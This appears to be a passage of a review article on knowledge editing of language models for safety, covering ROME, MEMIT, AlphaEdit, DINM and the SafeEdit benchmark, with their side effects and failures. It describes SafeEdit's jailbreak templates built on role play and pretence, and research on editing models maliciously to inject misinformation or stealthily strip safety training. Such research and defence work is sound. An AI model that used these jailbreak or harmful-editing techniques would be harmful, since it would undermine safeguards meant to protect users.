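# Criticisms of knowledge editing as a way to make language models safer, and Ningyu Zhang's part in the debate

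## How knowledge editing works and why Zhang's group proposed it for safety

Knowledge editing (or model editing) is a group of techniques for changing a trained language model's answers on a specific point without retraining it. Most of them alter a few of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. Researchers first wanted to use editing to correct facts, since a model has no record of anything after its training data ends, and retraining a large model to fix one outdated answer costs far too much. If an edit can replace an outdated answer with a current one, it might also make a model safer by replacing a harmful answer with a refusal. Critics doubt this, saying that editing damages general abilities, does not carry over to related facts, and hides unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

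Ningyu Zhang co-wrote much of the work in dispute. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and Deng, 2024) describes him as an associate professor at Zhejiang University who leads a group on knowledge graphs and language processing. His group built EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that many of the critics also use, and published a benchmark for factual edits (KnowEdit), a benchmark for safety edits (SafeEdit) and a method for editing a model to refuse harmful requests (DINM). All of this is joint work, and its positions are those of the teams that wrote it.

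### What an edit changes

Knowledge editing research borrowed its format for facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit replaces (subject, relation, old object) with (subject, relation, new object). *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced KnowEdit, uses the example of changing (United States, president, Donald Trump) to (United States, president, Joe Biden). Trump has since returned to office. EasyEdit's demonstration notebook includes edits in both directions, changing a model from Biden to Trump and back again.

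An editor F takes a model θ and a piece of knowledge k and returns a new model θ′ = F(θ, k). The study requires θ′ to differ from θ on k and agree with it on everything else. An edit can insert, modify or erase a fact. Erasure is the closest of these to safety work, and Zhang and his co-authors intended it for removing biases, harmful knowledge and private data.

Researchers usually check an edit with four tests. For the Trump-to-Biden edit they would look like this:

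- Reliability: ask the question used for the edit, "Who is the president of the United States?" The model should answer Joe Biden.
- Generalization: ask it in other words, such as "Who holds the American presidency?" The answer should again be Joe Biden.
- Locality: ask something the edit has no bearing on, such as the capital of the United States. The model should answer exactly as it did before, even if it was wrong before.
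- Portability: ask something that depends on the edited fact, such as who the First Lady is. The answer should now be Jill Biden.

Portability also covers aliases ("the USA" for "the United States") and the fact in reverse ("Which office does Joe Biden hold?"). KnowEdit combines reliability and generalization into one score, edit success, and adds a fluency score that falls when the model repeats itself.

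Portability is hard to reconcile with the formal definition, which requires every other fact to stay the same. An edit that changes who is president, for example, must also change who is First Lady. A correct edit therefore changes some other facts (the *ripple effect*) and leaves the rest alone, but the triple doesn't specify which facts should change.

### Finding the weights and changing them

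Modern language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a small network called an MLP. The MLP has two weight matrices. In outline,

MLP(x) = f(x·W₁)·W₂

where f is a simple nonlinear function. On an influential reading of this structure, which Mor Geva and colleagues put forward, W₁ holds keys that match patterns in the input and W₂ holds values that push the output towards particular words. If that is right, a fact has something like an address, and an editor could go there and overwrite it.

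Locate-then-edit methods apply this idea directly. The best known are ROME and MEMIT, both from Kevin Meng and colleagues. They start with causal tracing, which estimates how much each hidden state (the vector one layer passes to the next) contributes to the model's answer. They then solve an optimization problem to find new values of W₂ at the place they found. ROME changes one matrix for one fact at a time, while MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts in one batch. Zhang and colleagues mapped the resulting changes and found that those from ROME and MEMIT fell mostly on one or a few columns of the matrix, while those from ordinary fine-tuning were spread much more evenly.

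The KnowEdit study suggests that causal tracing finds the entity a fact is about, not the whole fact. The study ran the tracing on a fact about the Japanese band SMAP, a question that follows from that fact, and an unrelated fact about the band. The tracing pointed to roughly the same layers each time. The slides for *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) state more bluntly that "we do NOT fully understand knowledge structure in LLMs".

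The question does not arise with other editors. SERAC keeps edits in an external memory and sends relevant questions to a second, smaller model, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. MEND trains an auxiliary network to turn a requested correction into a weight change. EasyEdit, which the group launched in March 2023, runs all of these through one interface on models of 1 to 65 billion parameters and reports the four test scores. Critics and defenders both use this code, so its faults affect both sides. In November 2024 the maintainers fixed computational bugs affecting ROME and MEMIT and revised KnowEdit's main results, which improved. In March 2025 they added a second evaluation procedure, taken from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, because it was closer to real use.

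KnowEdit is a cleaned-up collection of six existing datasets. Five cover recent facts from Wikidata, question answering, errors in machine-written biographies, deliberately false facts, and the sentiment a chatbot expresses on a topic. The sixth, Sanitation, tests erasure with questions about private information, such as a home address, to which the edited model should reply that it does not know. Of the existing methods, ROME did best on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The edited model withheld 85% of the target answers, but it kept its original answer on only about half of the questions that the edit should not have affected. SERAC, MEND and one form of fine-tuning erased nothing. So in 2024 the group's own benchmark gave little reason to expect that fact editors would work as safety tools without changes.

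### The safety argument

As early as 2023, Zhang, Yao and Deng suggested in a conference tutorial, *Editing Large Language Models*, that editing "could help mitigate" toxic or harmful output. Zhang and colleagues were more confident in a second tutorial a year later, writing that editing offers "a viable strategy" for security and privacy problems because it lets models discard harmful information. They also warned that misapplied editing could make a model produce harmful content. Zhang was scheduled to give the introduction and lead the closing discussion at both tutorials.

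Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the full argument in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024). Standard safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example refusals, or by preference optimization, which rewards better answers over worse ones; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form. Models trained this way refuse a plain harmful question fairly reliably, but answer it when it is put inside a well-made attack prompt. Wang and colleagues based their explanation on work by Andrew Lee and colleagues, who had found that DPO leaves "toxic" weights in place and only suppresses their activation. An unusual prompt could then activate them again. Editing those weights would leave less for the prompt to activate.

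Even if Lee's finding holds, it is not enough to show that editing would work as a remedy. The responsible weights also have to be few enough to find, and separable enough from the rest that changing them does no wider harm. Factual editing relies on the same assumptions about facts, and the trouble with causal tracing suggests they are hard to check.

The second attraction of knowledge editing is its permanence. Zhang and colleagues argue that a change in the weights is part of the model, so a user cannot get around it even with access to those weights. They are presumably contrasting editing with an output filter, which anyone running their own copy of a model can remove. But none of the study's experiments tests an edited model against an attacker, and someone with the weights can also edit them again, as the notebook that swaps presidents back and forth demonstrates.

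Editing may also need only one example and a few minutes to adjust one matrix, whereas fine-tuning for safety needs many labelled examples and a lot of computing power.

Wang and colleagues went on to propose DINM, a method that uses a single example and ten update steps. On Mistral-7B, it took less GPU memory than SFT or DPO. The Chinese-language study *Safety Analysis of Large Model Content Generation Based on Knowledge Editing* also argues that editing needs few resources. It found editing promising for safety, though the edited models wrote less fluently than the researchers had hoped.

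Earlier safety edits had mostly targeted single words by weakening whatever made a model produce them. Zhang and colleagues saw that this was flawed, because a model that cannot write the word "bomb" also cannot warn people against building one. They wanted edits that act on the meaning of a whole response.

### SafeEdit

Testing such edits required a new benchmark. According to Wang and colleagues, existing collections of harmful questions often lacked attack prompts, so models with safety training refused to answer, and collections of attacks lacked safe answers to edit towards.

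SafeEdit covers nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each, 540 in all. The team then gathered 48 attack templates, which are texts with a slot for the question, from websites and research papers and wrote some by hand. Of the 48, 38 use pretence, such as role play or an invented research setting. For each combination of question and template, GPT-4 wrote a safe response (an apology and a reason for refusing), and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote one that was usually unsafe. The test set has 1,350 combinations, made from ten questions per category and fifteen templates.

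A classifier decides whether a response is safe. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 1,800 responses that human annotators had labelled. It reached about 97% accuracy on held-out examples, compared with 86% for the model they started from. They had found public moderation services inaccurate on this material, and GPT-4 often refused to judge it.

Defense success is the share of safe responses to the prompt used for the edit. Defense generalization is the share of safe responses to other harmful prompts, and SafeEdit measures it on four kinds: the same question without a template, the same question in a different template, a different question in the same template, and a different question in a different template. The benchmark also scores fluency, question answering and summarization to detect side effects.

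### DINM step by step

ROME and MEMIT need to locate a subject in the prompt, and an attack prompt several sentences long rarely has a clear one. DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) compares whole responses instead. It is named after a technique surgeons use to monitor nerve function during an operation. DINM needs one adversarial prompt X, a safe response and an unsafe response, and works as follows.

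1. Run the safe and unsafe responses through the model and record the hidden state h after every layer ℓ. Choose the layer where the two differ most, measured by ordinary Euclidean distance:

   ℓ_toxic = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂

2. Freeze every weight in the model except the second MLP matrix of that layer, which the paper calls the toxic region.

3. Adjust that matrix by gradient descent for ten steps, to minimize

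   L_total = c_edit·L_e + L_c

4. Append a fixed system prompt S to every user query, both during the edit and afterwards. It tells the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

The first term of the loss is L_e = −log P(safe response | X, S), where P is the probability under the model at that step. It shrinks as the safe response becomes more likely. The second term, L_c, penalizes collateral changes. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, between the edited and original models' predictions on an ordinary request from a general instruction-following dataset. L_c is zero if the predictions are identical. The constant c_edit sets the balance between the two terms, and the team used 0.1.

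In practice, the choice of layer varied little between prompts. On Mistral-7B-v0.1, the search chose the last layer, the 32nd, for all 1,350 test prompts. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it chose the 29th for 1,147 of them and the 30th or 32nd for the others. DINM's scores measure the combined effect of the edited matrix and the instruction added in the system prompt.

### The headline results

The table shows the percentage of safe responses before editing and after each of four methods. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer on the example. Ext-Sub trains a helpful model and a toxic one and uses the difference between them to subtract the toxic part. It has no defense success score because it does not edit on individual prompts.

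| Method | LLaMA2: defense success | LLaMA2: average defense generalization | Mistral: defense success | Mistral: average defense generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 44.44 | 43.51 | 41.33 | 47.30 |
| FT-L | 97.70 | 68.12 | 69.85 | 54.27 |
| MEND | 92.88 | 62.47 | 88.74 | 66.12 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 58.92 | – | 53.12 |
| DINM | 96.02 | 86.74 | 95.41 | 96.84 |

(For FT-L, Wang and colleagues print averages of 74.04 and 57.38, which include defense success. The figures here average the four generalization scores alone, as the paper does for the other methods.)

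DINM's lead on LLaMA2 comes from unfamiliar templates. Before any edit, the model responded safely to 84.30% of harmful questions asked without a template, but to only about 21% when both the question and the template were new. After an FT-L edit, it responded safely to 96.53% of new questions in the template used for the edit, but to only 38.81% when the template was also new, so FT-L seems to have mostly taught the model to recognize one attack. DINM reached 77.54% when both were new. Its edits also improved safety in other categories. For example, an edit on an offensive prompt made the model safer on questions about privacy or physical harm.

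DINM's advantage over conventional safety training is smaller. On a separate test set, DINM averaged 97.12% on Mistral, compared with 93.70% for DPO and 87.53% for SFT. On LLaMA2, the paper's main table lists 92.20% for DINM and 84.20% for DPO, but the appendix lists the three edits behind DINM's average as 84.32%, 87.53% and 92.84%, which average 88.23%. The choice of example evidently matters, and the weakest edit only matched DPO. Still, DINM used one example, while DPO used a whole training set. The edited models also produced repetitive text, and Mistral became worse at answering questions. Wang and colleagues left repeated edits to the same model for future work.

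The group has since broadened its approach to safety beyond permanent edits. In April 2025 it released EasyEdit2, which steers a model while it runs, for instance by adding a vector to its internal activations, without changing its weights. *Take Control of What Your LLM Knows and Does* (2025), a post that Zhang wrote with Ziwen Xu, Jizhan Fang and Yunzhi Yao, introduces the new version with the remark that "knowledge editing alone is not enough". The first use the post lists for steering is preventing sensitive or harmful output, though it still recommends weight edits for removing toxic content.

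## Damage to general abilities

ROME can change a fact, such as who is president, by rewriting the matrix W₂ in one layer. Every word the model later processes still passes through that matrix, whether the model is summarizing an article or doing arithmetic, so an edit can harm skills unrelated to the edited fact. The locality test can easily miss this harm because it usually consists of short factual questions.

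Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for such harm directly in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used EasyEdit to apply four editors (KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT) to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. They then tested the edited models on eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning, dialogue, summarization and two kinds of question answering.

KN identifies individual neurons that seem to express a fact and adds to their weights. A single KN edit reduced scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks, though it changed less than 1% of the parameters. With ROME, scores fell more slowly, fluctuating as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, scores mostly fell as the number of facts in a batch grew.

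The KN result is the most dramatic of these and probably the least representative. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, also saw KN ruin a model within ten edits, while other editors left the same model largely intact. The gradual decline seen with ROME is more typical of editing.

### Why the damage adds up

Gu and colleagues blame overfitting. An edit adds an update ΔW to the original weights W, and in their view the update fits the new fact too closely, noise included, and changes more than it needs to. They measured the relative change in each element of the matrix, δ = |ΔW/W|, while ROME edited GPT-2 XL:

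| Number of edits | Elements with δ above 0.077 | Elements with δ above 0.171 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

After fifteen edits, more than half of the matrix had moved by over 17%. This shows that the weights drift, but not that the drift causes the loss of ability. Their remedy, RECT, is a better test of that. RECT ranks the elements of an update by δ, keeps the top k% and sets the rest to zero:

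ΔW̄ᵢⱼ = ΔWᵢⱼ if δᵢⱼ is in the top k%, and 0 otherwise

RECT limits excessive change by keeping only the largest changes, on the reasoning that these carry the new fact while the many small ones are mostly noise that still disturbs everything else. When RECT kept the top 40% of changes, the edited models retained over 94% of their reliability and generalization, and locality improved. Keeping a random 40% worked less well, and keeping only the top 20% began to lose the edit. RECT also preserved general abilities better on most tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem, and Gu and colleagues did not know whether the benefit would last over more edits.

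Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) described a second cause in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*. Repeated edits make the edited matrix grow out of proportion to the others, so its layer contributes more and more to the model's output. Their method, ENCORE, stops each optimization early and limits this growth. They report 10,000 sequential edits with no loss of performance on downstream tasks.

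### How many edits a model can take

Li, Liu and colleagues tested more editors over longer runs of edits, using benchmarks of world knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and reading. Most editors preserved the abilities of Llama2-7B for fewer than 20 edits. PMET, a relative of MEMIT, preserved them for hundreds. At 10,000 edits, ROME, MEMIT and PMET all left models that answered any input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect". Models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly. Larger models also declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT or PMET.

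Those results date from 2024, and the editor that most later work tries to beat is AlphaEdit, from Junfeng Fang and colleagues. AlphaEdit tries to make an update invisible to everything the model should keep. If k is the key that an input produces (the vector that reaches W₂), AlphaEdit looks for an update with

k·ΔW = 0, so that k·(W₂ + ΔW) = k·W₂

for every key belonging to preserved knowledge. Updates of this kind lie in what mathematicians call the null space of those keys. With a perfect null space the guarantee would be exact. But AlphaEdit estimates it from a finite sample of keys, so, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains, a little of each update leaks through, and the leaks accumulate.

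Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The AlphaEdit paper found general abilities largely unchanged after 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) largely supports the claim that abilities do not collapse suddenly, and describes a gradual decline up to 10,000 edits. In the same runs, however, the model lost most of what MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, measures, with scores falling from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

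Other experiments had worse results. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), models edited with either AlphaEdit or MEMIT lost both the edits and their general language ability after 2,000 sequential edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes how Llama 3 collapsed over the course of 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the main directions of the edited matrix rotated far from where they started.

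In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), three of five pairings of model and editor fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, including AlphaEdit on a Qwen model (27.5%, where guessing gives 25%) and MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%). MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5%. These failures are the most worrying result for anyone relying on the standard tests, which would have passed all of these models because edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality looked normal.

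Repeated editing seems to do more harm than the number of facts edited. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also covers batch editing, which computes all the changes together and still worked at 10,000 edits. An operator who keeps the original model could therefore redo all the edits in one batch whenever a new one comes in, though this would take extra computation.

Another approach is to leave the original weights unchanged. WISE, an editor from Zhang's group, stores new knowledge in a side memory. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports a test of 7,000 edits to LLaMA-3 in which AlphaEdit scored 0.02 on reliability and zero on locality. WISE left all the unrelated answers intact but recalled only 59% of its edits, and 43% after 15,000. The paper's own method, also called MEMOIR, scored 0.87 on reliability at 15,000. *UltraEdit* (2025), whose method recalibrates itself as the model changes, also reports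 stable edit scores over long runs. These figures come from the methods' own developers, and edit scores are a poor substitute for tests of general ability. With the established locate-then-edit methods, models still normally collapse under sequential editing, usually somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

### What Zhang's group found

In the KnowEdit study, Zhang and colleagues came to a milder conclusion. They made five consecutive edits to Llama2-7B-Chat with each of five editors, then ran general benchmarks. (AdaLoRA trains small added matrices in place of the original weights.)

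| Model | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | TriviaQA | XSum | MMLU | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.55 | 64.91 | 45.39 | 22.34 | 6.87 | 27.81 |
| FT-L | 50.78 | 67.79 | 34.60 | 22.31 | 7.64 | 28.56 |
| MEND | 49.80 | 65.23 | 45.63 | 22.09 | 7.64 | 27.49 |
| ROME | 48.89 | 65.45 | 45.19 | 22.46 | 7.43 | 27.38 |
| MEMIT | 49.80 | 65.12 | 45.26 | 22.34 | 7.00 | 28.27 |
| AdaLoRA | 49.39 | 65.07 | 45.29 | 22.31 | 6.90 | 27.72 |

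Editing with FT-L cut the model's TriviaQA score by almost a quarter, but the other methods changed scores little. The MMLU results can't be used as evidence either way, because the unedited model scored 6.87%, far below what guessing would give. The test software was probably failing to read the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing methods make factual updates with "minimal disruptions" to a model's abilities. They limit this claim to five updates when they discuss the table, but omit the number from the summary of findings at the front of the study. They also mixed edits from three datasets and applied up to 1,000 in sequence with FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA. Edit scores had dropped dramatically for all three methods by the end, and AdaLoRA's were fairly stable for only about the first 100 edits. They attribute the drop to the methods repeatedly changing the same few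 layers, using calculations based on the model as it was before editing.

So the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Five edits fall well inside the range that Li, Liu and colleagues found safe, and both sides saw editing break down over long sequences of edits. The two sides also share researchers. Jia-Chen Gu, the first author of the 2024 critique, is also an author of the KnowEdit study, and Gu and Zhang worked with others on CaKE, a later editing method.

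### What one safety edit costs

DINM makes only one edit, so the number of edits can't explain the harm it does. Wang and colleagues admit that it compromises general abilities but call the impact "relatively minor". They also describe the small side effects on LLaMA2 as consistent with Gu and colleagues' paper, which is a strange citation because that paper's main message is that editing does significant harm.

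On Mistral-7B, the DINM edit lowered the question answering score from 51.24 to 47.53, a loss of about 7% that one might call minor, and the summarization score from 16.43 to 13.01, a loss of about 21%. FT-L and MEND raised both scores but defended the model far less well.

Wang and colleagues traced some of the loss to refusals. When they asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models typically apologized and said they had no opinions or biases. The models had learned to imitate the example refusal too widely, which Wang and colleagues call overfitting.

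DINM's loss includes a term, L_c, that penalizes collateral changes and should have prevented this. Wang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn to see what it contributed. The last column gives the share of safe responses when both the harmful question and the attack template were new.

| Mistral-7B | Question answering | Summarization | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.24 | 16.43 | 48.70 |
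| Full DINM | 47.53 | 13.01 | 93.59 |
| Without L_c | 46.05 | 12.01 | 93.37 |
| Edit without the system prompt | 50.63 | 17.61 | 60.60 |
| System prompt without the edit | 40.82 | 13.25 | 74.81 |

L_c, a penalty computed on one ordinary request, recovered only 1.5 points of question answering and one point of summarization. On LLaMA2, question answering was better without it (54.75 against 53.37). One ordinary request is evidently a poor proxy for everything else a model can do.

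The table also suggests that the weight change is not the main cause of the losses on these two tasks. Without the added system prompt, the edited model answered questions almost as well as the original and summarized slightly better. The prompt alone lowered the question-answering score by more than ten points, but without it, DINM loses much of its protection against new attacks.

Conventional safety training sometimes damaged question answering far more than DINM did. In a separate comparison on Mistral, the question-answering score fell to 10.25 after SFT and 6.12 after DPO, while DINM averaged 42.88 over three edits. Summarization improved under SFT and DPO, however, so those models had not lost their general competence. They may have been refusing questions or answering in a form that the scorer rejected. On LLaMA2, the question-answering scores were close, at 54.63 after SFT, 50.14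 after DPO and 51.62 after DINM. The comparison supports DINM over these particular training runs on Mistral, but not over safety training in general.

### Over-editing and a way around it

Question answering and summarization, which SafeEdit originally used to measure general abilities, can miss severe damage from an edit. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, added a more direct test to SafeEdit. They gave a model harmless instructions before and after the edit and scored how similar its answers were in meaning. After a DINM edit, the score was 66.16 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 13.55 on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and 3.92 on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. On LLaMA3, fluency on harmless requests also fell from 7.89 to 1.20, but question answering fell only from 64.83 to 62.98.

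This is a much more serious objection to DINM than the figures from Wang and colleagues. A factual edit should affect one fact and what follows from it, but a safety edit has to spread to harmful requests that the editor has never seen, and a single example gives little information about how far the edit should spread.

Lu and colleagues tried to supply the missing boundary. Their method, ToxEdit, works in three steps:

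1. Train a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from a hidden state inside the model.
2. Copy the second MLP matrix of the chosen layer, and edit only the copy.
3. Send requests that the classifier flags through the edited copy, and all others through the original.

With ToxEdit, similarity on harmless instructions rose to about 95 or more on all three models, and around 98% of responses to other attacks were safe. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every request through the edited matrix, similarity on LLaMA3 dropped to 6.71. The edit was still as destructive as DINM's, and ToxEdit avoided the damage by keeping harmless requests away from the edited matrix.

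This approach loses much of what made editing attractive for safety. The classifier needed 6,000 training prompts, while DINM needs one example. The original matrix also stays in the model, so someone with access to the weights could presumably switch off the routing and restore the old behaviour. The classifier is also less reliable against unfamiliar attacks. Without jailbreak prompts in its training data, the rate of safe responses to the same question in a new template fell from 98.96% to 75.88%.

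Zhang's group has since studied the trade-off in general terms. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, a paper with Zhang as last and corresponding author, treat weight changes and steering vectors as versions of one operation on a layer:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here h is the layer's input, b is a constant the layer adds, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the intervention. For each prompt they took two matched answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. Preference is how strongly the model favours the first answer over the second. Utility is how likely the model is to produce either answer, which serves as a measure of whether it can still write a sensible one.

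Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference rose in proportion to the strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as the intervention grew in either direction. They suggest that training confines a model's activations to a limited region, and that a strong intervention moves them outside it, where later layers can't process them properly. Their new training method, SPLIT, reduces the trade-off for steering but does not eliminate it.

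They did not test DINM or any factual editor, but their local weight updates changed the same kind of matrix that DINM edits. Their curves also fit the rest of the evidence, which shows that small changes do little visible harm and large or accumulated ones do a lot. The group has moved some way from its earlier position of "minimal disruptions".

### Weaker safeguards and misuse

Editing can also damage a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Li, Liu and colleagues found that scores on two safety-related benchmarks slipped after dozens of ordinary factual edits. One of the benchmarks measures truthfulness, so the result was only indirect evidence about refusals.

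In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, tested refusals directly. They made harmless factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked it harmful questions and judged the answers with the SafeEdit classifier. Before any edits, 12.3% of the answers were unsafe. With AlphaEdit, the share was unchanged after 500 edits but rose to 21.0% after 2,000. It then fell to 17.9% after 2,500, perhaps because the model was becoming less able to answer anything. MEMIT raised the share less, to 14.9% after 2,500 edits. Qwen3-4B collapsed at 3,500 edits with AlphaEdit.

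Their remedy extends AlphaEdit's idea. It protects the keys for ordinary knowledge and also those that harmful questions produce when the model refuses them, and it nudges each update in a direction associated with refusal. With this method, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% throughout. A model edited to fix facts needs its safety tests repeated after a long series of edits, even if every edit was harmless.

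Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that editing is dangerous because it takes little computing power, is effective and is easy to obtain, and they name EasyEdit among the tools that make it so. Someone could alter a public model to spread misinformation or ignore its safety training, then share it as an improved version. The researchers also call editing stealthy, meaning it leaves the model's other knowledge and abilities intact. They acknowledge that editing can damage abilities in some conditions, but consider this fixable.

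The experiments behind the claim of stealth used very few edits. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues, again including Gu, compared benchmark scores before and after harmful edits and found almost no difference. The 2024 version of the paper makes clear that this was after one edit. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports much the same result after five. The worry about stealth and the KnowEdit study's reassurance therefore rest on the same observation, that a handful of factual edits does little visible damage.

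Longer sequences of edits might reveal an attacker, but not reliably. In the SAME experiments, Llama-3 still scored between 0.53 and 0.61 on MMLU after 1,000 edits with the three standard editors, even when half of the edits were harmful.

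## Edits that do not carry over to related facts

Even when an edit leaves a model's general abilities intact, the model may give the new answer to the question used for the edit but still use the old answer when reasoning about related facts. That would be a serious fault in a safety tool, since people rarely ask for harmful information in the exact form an editor anticipated.

### One edit, six tests

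Take the Trump-to-Biden edit again. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, proposed six criteria for judging what happens around an edit like this. For the president, they might look as follows:

| Criterion | Question | Answer after a correct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Who is the president of the USA? | Joe Biden (new) |
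| Logical generalization | Which office does Joe Biden hold? | President (new) |
| Compositionality I | Who is the president's wife? | Jill Biden (new) |
| Compositionality II | Who is president of the country that contains the Grand Canyon? | Joe Biden (new) |
| Preservation | Who else has been president? | Barack Obama, among others (unchanged) |
| Relation specificity | What is the capital of the United States? | Washington (unchanged) |

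Compositionality appears twice because the edited fact can be used in the first or last step of the reasoning. The model has to work out who is president first when it names the president's wife, and last when it answers the Grand Canyon question.

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark around these criteria. The abstract gives its size as 5,000 edits, but the breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false statements about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, which they derived from Wikidata using fixed rules.

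The tests covered MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand, so failed edits and missing knowledge cannot explain the scores. Average accuracy was only 38% to 66%. The edited models had little trouble with aliases, but on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT got only 29% of the logical consequences right and preserved only 39% of the subject's other facts in the relation specificity test.

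In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model repeated the old answer about a fifth of the time. In 45% of cases it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text.

The best results came from a method that changes no weights. It puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and it beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The same model could evidently combine the new fact with others when the prompt included it, so weak reasoning can't fully explain ROME's scores.

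Later editing methods have not solved the problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the edited models made 62.5% of the changes that should have followed and lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, lost the most of these facts, 71.2%. It protects a general sample of facts, which may include few about the subject of the edit.

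Huang and colleagues found that damage was worse where the facts to preserve lay close together in the model's internal representation. With their method, they plan the new values for a whole group of related facts together and abandon an edit if the plan fails a check. This improved both measures by at least 7%, but much of the problem remains.

### When the right consequences are unclear

All of these scores depend on someone knowing what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. For example, if a model is edited to reflect that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could now live in many other places, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one.

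Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. They took it from philosophical work on belief revision, which asks how a rational person should absorb new information. The right conclusion can also depend on the model's earlier beliefs, and they found no editing study that had taken these into account. The consequences of an absurd edit, such as changing the model's answer about what the moon is made of to cheese, are hard even to begin listing.

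The president example is easier because the answers can be checked against real-world facts. But the edit alone doesn't determine who becomes secretary of state, and if the edit is false, there are no real-world facts to check against. RippleEdits mostly avoids this problem by testing only what its rules can derive. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the formal definition of editing than to the low scores. It is especially strong for safety edits, because no such rule can derive how far they should reach.

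Hase and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what should follow from each edit. They trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on data from an artificial world where, for example, a person's place of study affects their likely occupation. A separate statistical model calculated what a rational agent should believe after each edit. They then edited the language model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

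The edits changed the facts they targeted, but when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. The test used one editing method on a tiny model, and the researchers accept that a larger model might do better. Still, unclear goals can't explain the failure, because the goals were clear in the world used for the test.

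### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, make a more basic criticism. They suspect that editing methods create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer that depends little on the words in between. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the edit has changed the model's knowledge, the model should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

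They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models and four datasets, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Three of the datasets (MCF, ZsRE and MQuAKE) are standard collections, and the fourth, WCF, is a set of false facts from KnowEdit. The table gives their results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures show how often the model produced the exact answer in the edit, and the last shows how often it classified the edited statement as true.

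| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCF | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| WCF | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |

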